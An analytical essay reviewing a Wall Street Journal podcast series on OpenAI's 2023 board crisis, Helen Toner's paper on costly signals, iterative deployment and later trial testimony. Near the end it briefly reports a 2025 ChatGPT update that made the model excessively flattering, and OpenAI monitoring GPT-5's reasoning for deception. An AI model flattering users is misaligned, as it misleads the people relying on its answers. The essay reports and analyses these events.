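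## How the series weighs growth against OpenAI's promises of caution

Linebaugh draws the series together in the last few minutes of Episode 4. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. OpenAI's founders promised to be open, to put safety first, and to work for humanity instead of shareholders.
2. Building AGI cost far more than donors would give, so OpenAI turned to investors.
3. The investors' money, and then ChatGPT's success, changed the company.
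4. OpenAI is therefore now much closer to the kind of company it was trying not to be. It is "the big tech of AI."

The first two steps are solid. For the third, Linebaugh points out that OpenAI sells products, has opened an app store and hopes to make billions of dollars in revenue. It also became less open. Bilawal Sidhu, host of The TED AI Show, says in *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024) that OpenAI stopped sharing its code in 2020, starting with GPT-3, though he accepts there can be good reasons to keep code private.

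A company can sell products and still test them carefully, so the comparison with big tech shows only that OpenAI gave up its independence from investors. Evidence of carelessness has to come from how OpenAI released its models and how Altman treated the board that supervised him.

Keach Hagey, a Journal reporter, takes a bleaker view than Linebaugh. She says that "no governance structure or highfalutin principles in the world" can withstand such enormous sums, and that wealthy backers will eventually get their way.

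One company's example can't establish a rule that broad. OpenAI's board had the power to fire Altman, but it lost the fight within days, partly because investors were furious. Hagey also says in the same episode that the board hurt itself by never explaining its decision, and that many employees wanted to work for Altman. The events support the narrower claim that legal control of a company gives little power when its staff and backers can all leave together.

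### False answers and copyrighted text

People complained early on about ChatGPT's false answers and the copyrighted text in its training data. OpenAI had admitted the first problem on launch day and responded mainly by building more accurate models. According to the think tank AEI (2025), most coverage of GPT-5's release in August 2025 focused on improvements such as fewer hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). ChatGPT now makes fewer errors, but in a test that NPR reported in November 2026, about one in ten of its answers on voting logistics was wrong or out of date.

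The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, while the series was still coming out, saying they had trained models on its articles without permission. OpenAI replied that such training is fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, and that word-for-word repetition of articles is a rare bug. The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance.

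### Helen Toner's paper

Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, which she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. Linebaugh tells listeners that the paper criticised OpenAI and questioned whether it had released ChatGPT responsibly, but she doesn't explain what the paper was about.

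Its subject is how governments and companies can judge whether others mean what they say about AI. Promises are cheap, so Imbrie, Daniels and Toner recommend looking for *costly signals*, statements or actions that will cost the sender something if it backs down. The cost can be political, reputational or financial. They describe four kinds:

- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
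- **Sunk costs:** paying at the start, for example by building facilities for testing.
- **Installment costs:** taking on a commitment that will keep costing money later, such as continuing checks on an AI system.
- **Reducible costs:** paying at the start for something that may earn the money back, such as a model whose workings are easier to interpret.

Two of the three case studies are about governments. The last is about companies that make language models, and compares OpenAI with Anthropic.

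OpenAI's signal of its commitment to safety was the system card, a long document about GPT-4's risks that it published with the model. Researchers who wanted to understand those risks received it well, but the three authors argue that it was less effective as a signal because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier overshadowed it. ChatGPT's popularity made other companies hurry, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its reviews faster. The authors thought this looked much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

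Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similarly capable. It gave up possible revenue by waiting, which made its concern for safety more believable. The paper contrasts this delay with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release "appeared to spur."

The claim about Google is well supported, since Google cited ChatGPT when it decided to take more risks. The praise for Anthropic is more generous than the evidence warrants. Anthropic gave something up by waiting, but it entered the same market a few months later. The criticism of OpenAI is milder than Linebaugh's summary implies. The paper doesn't accuse OpenAI of setting out to start a race, and it suggests that OpenAI skipped detailed safety testing for ChatGPT because customers were already using GPT-3.5 widely.

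Altman was angry anyway. Deepa Seetharaman says in Episode 4 that he told Toner a board member shouldn't criticise the company this way. Futurism recounts an email, seen by The New York Times, in which he said the paper put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. He had a point, because a regulator could have quoted a director's criticism against the company. But the directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission, not to promoting its products. Toner defended the paper as academic work, though she told the board she wished she had phrased some things better.

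Altman then spoke to other directors separately and tried to have her removed. Linebaugh says he misrepresented one independent director as being on his side, but doesn't name the person. The director was Tasha McCauley, according to 2026 trial testimony reported in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quotes, thought the paper was a pretext for removing Toner. Three of the six board members worked at OpenAI. Without Toner, they would have been a majority of five and could have chosen new directors who agreed with Altman. According to Willison's *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, the directors had been arguing for more than a year about issues including how to fill empty seats. Gwern's theory would explain why Altman reacted so strongly to an obscure paper, but it is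 a guess about his motives. It also depends on Altman being able to count on Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who voted to fire him a few weeks later.

### Why the board fired Altman

Toner told The TED AI Show that the press had "way overplayed" her paper. By her account, its content had nothing to do with the firing. She said the problem was that Altman lied to other directors about her, when they were already talking seriously about removing him. Seetharaman gives a similar account in Episode 4, comparing the board's growing distrust to paper cuts, none of them fatal.

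Sutskever brought the board a list of about 20 incidents in which he said Altman had misled executives. Sutskever also had a grievance of his own, because Altman had told him he would set the company's research direction and then promoted someone else into a role that seemed to include it. Other senior executives separately complained that Altman was pitting people against each other. Toner later said that two executives had used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent the board screenshots.

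Documents that came out later support the Journal's reporting. A memo from Sutskever alleged a "consistent pattern of lying," according to a report from The Information discussed in *OpenAI* (Zvi, 2025). Sutskever also collected seventy pages of Slack messages. According to Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, he sent them as disappearing messages because he feared Altman. These records show that the complaints were serious and detailed, but Sutskever wanted Altman gone, so they don't establish that every complaint was fair.

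The known complaints relate to safety mostly indirectly, since few were about an unsafe product. Toner says Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes were working. If she is right, the board could not do the job that OpenAI's promises depended on.

The board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid." Two days later it hired an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive, and employees responded on Slack with middle-finger emojis. More than 95% of the 770 staff, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors brought him back and resigned. Altman returned four days after the firing, and Toner and another independent director left the board.

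### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's best answer to the series is its policy of *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a succession of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, and learning from how people use them. Laboratory tests can't reveal everything that millions of people will try. Gradual releases also give schools, companies and governments time to adjust while the models are still fairly weak. If a lab worked in secret until it had built AGI, everyone else would get no practice. On this view, releasing ChatGPT with an older model was a cautious choice.

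GPT-4 is the best example in OpenAI's favour. After training the model, OpenAI spent about seven months testing it and making it safer before release. OpenAI then published its system card, which described faults that a company concerned only with sales would have had reason to hide. OpenAI later introduced its Preparedness Framework, a process for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models.

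OpenAI can also point to its employees, who knew the company far better than the independent directors did. A spokesperson told the Journal that the senior leadership team had unanimously asked for Altman's return, and that this support showed he was an effective chief executive. After Toner's 2024 interview, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said an outside law firm's review had found that the board did not fire Altman over concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

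This is a good defence of gradual release, but it assumes that competitors don't speed up in response. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, called the competition after ChatGPT "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood them. OpenAI had recognised this danger. In its Charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to help it instead. ChatGPT's release didn't break that narrow promise, but it added to the kind of pressure the promise was meant to relieve.

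The months of testing also protected the public less than they seem to. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had put GPT-4 into Bing against OpenAI's advice before OpenAI released the model itself.

The staff letter is hard to interpret. Hagey thinks employees found Altman inspiring and enjoyed the work, and she also mentions the share sale that was about to make many of them rich. Toner adds that employees heard that the only options were Altman's immediate return or the end of OpenAI. She says some were also afraid he would retaliate if they opposed him. Outsiders can't check how many people felt that fear, because a frightened employee and a loyal one would both have signed. The letter shows that OpenAI would have struggled without Altman, but it provides little evidence about whether he had been honest with the board.

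### Evidence since the series ended

Toner made her most damaging claim in May 2024, four months after the last episode, when she told The TED AI Show that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter."

Toner repeated this under oath in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. She said in a video deposition that she was used to the board not being informed about things, the Daily Journal reported. McCauley testified that Altman hadn't told the board about the decision to launch. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

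All three have reasons to be critical, since Toner and McCauley voted to fire Altman, and Zilis has four children with Musk and works for his company Neuralink. But their accounts agree. "The board" here must mean the outside directors, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also members and knew about the launch. Altman could reasonably have thought that a modest preview of an old model didn't need the board's attention. That excuse is weaker if, as Toner says, he also withheld information about safety processes and his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund.

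McCauley's testimony also offers an alternative to Hagey's theory about money. She had believed that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), but the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. If so, the directors depended on information from the man they were supposed to supervise, a flaw that would have mattered even without billions of dollars at stake.

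Altman took the stand on May 12 to answer Musk's accusation that he "stole a charity" (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). He said Musk had himself wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, and had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla (Axios, 2026, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). The jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict was a clear legal victory for OpenAI, but it doesn't contradict the former directors' account of what Altman told them.

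OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation is a better test of whether investors get what they want. The company had proposed moving control from the nonprofit to the for-profit arm. In *Not for Private Gain*, an April 2025 open letter, legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose the plan. They argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to make sure AGI benefits humanity, not to build it.

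In May OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control after all. That October the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors. Investors exchanged their capped returns for ordinary shares, and by 2026 the foundation owned less than a quarter of the company. So Hagey was right about the money but only partly right about the governance, because outside pressure preserved the nonprofit's formal control. The events of 2023 are a reason to doubt how much that control matters.

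Another test came in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users noticed at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In one sense, iterative deployment had worked as intended, but OpenAI acknowledged that some of its expert testers had felt something was off before the release. It went ahead because other measurements looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. Letting signs of popularity outweigh a warning from its own testers is close to a concern raised in the series. OpenAI has also learned from deployment in more encouraging ways. AEI notes that with GPT-5, OpenAI became the first leading developer to say that it monitors a model's private reasoning in everyday use for signs of deception.

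In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported. In the terms of Toner's paper, this ties OpenAI's hands a little, because ignoring such a public proposal would be embarrassing. OpenAI has given up little for it so far. Two months earlier, New York assemblymember Alex Bores had accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents publicly.

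### The fairness of the series

Linebaugh had limited access to the people she was judging. Neither Altman nor Sutskever gave her an interview, though Sutskever's lawyer said some accounts of his actions were inaccurate. Toner, the only independent director she interviews, answers "pass" when asked whether the board thought OpenAI was close to AGI, and declines to discuss her paper or Altman's relationship with the board. The series therefore includes little about what the board knew about ChatGPT, which turned out to be some of the strongest evidence for its argument.

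The reporters handle their evidence carefully. Linebaugh includes OpenAI's response to the staff revolt and Altman's statement that he doesn't recall employee complaints at his first startup, Loopt, beyond the annual review process. Berber Jin says Altman resigned from the startup incubator Y Combinator after partners tried to push him out, whereas Toner later said flatly that he was fired. Linebaugh also plays Musk's guess that OpenAI had discovered something dangerous, but she presents it as one of several theories and follows it with the Journal's own, less dramatic findings.

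The series is least fair in how it treats OpenAI's reasons for releasing its models. Episode 4 doesn't explain iterative deployment, so listeners learn that OpenAI became a product company but not why it thought public releases could make AI safer. Like the omission of the profit cap in Episode 2, this makes OpenAI's change look simpler than it was.

The Journal's owner, News Corp, signed a deal in May 2024 to license its journalism to OpenAI. Readers of the Journal's later reporting on OpenAI should know about this business connection. But the deal came four months after the final episode, and the series, which ends by calling OpenAI "big tech", shows no sign of having been made to please the company.
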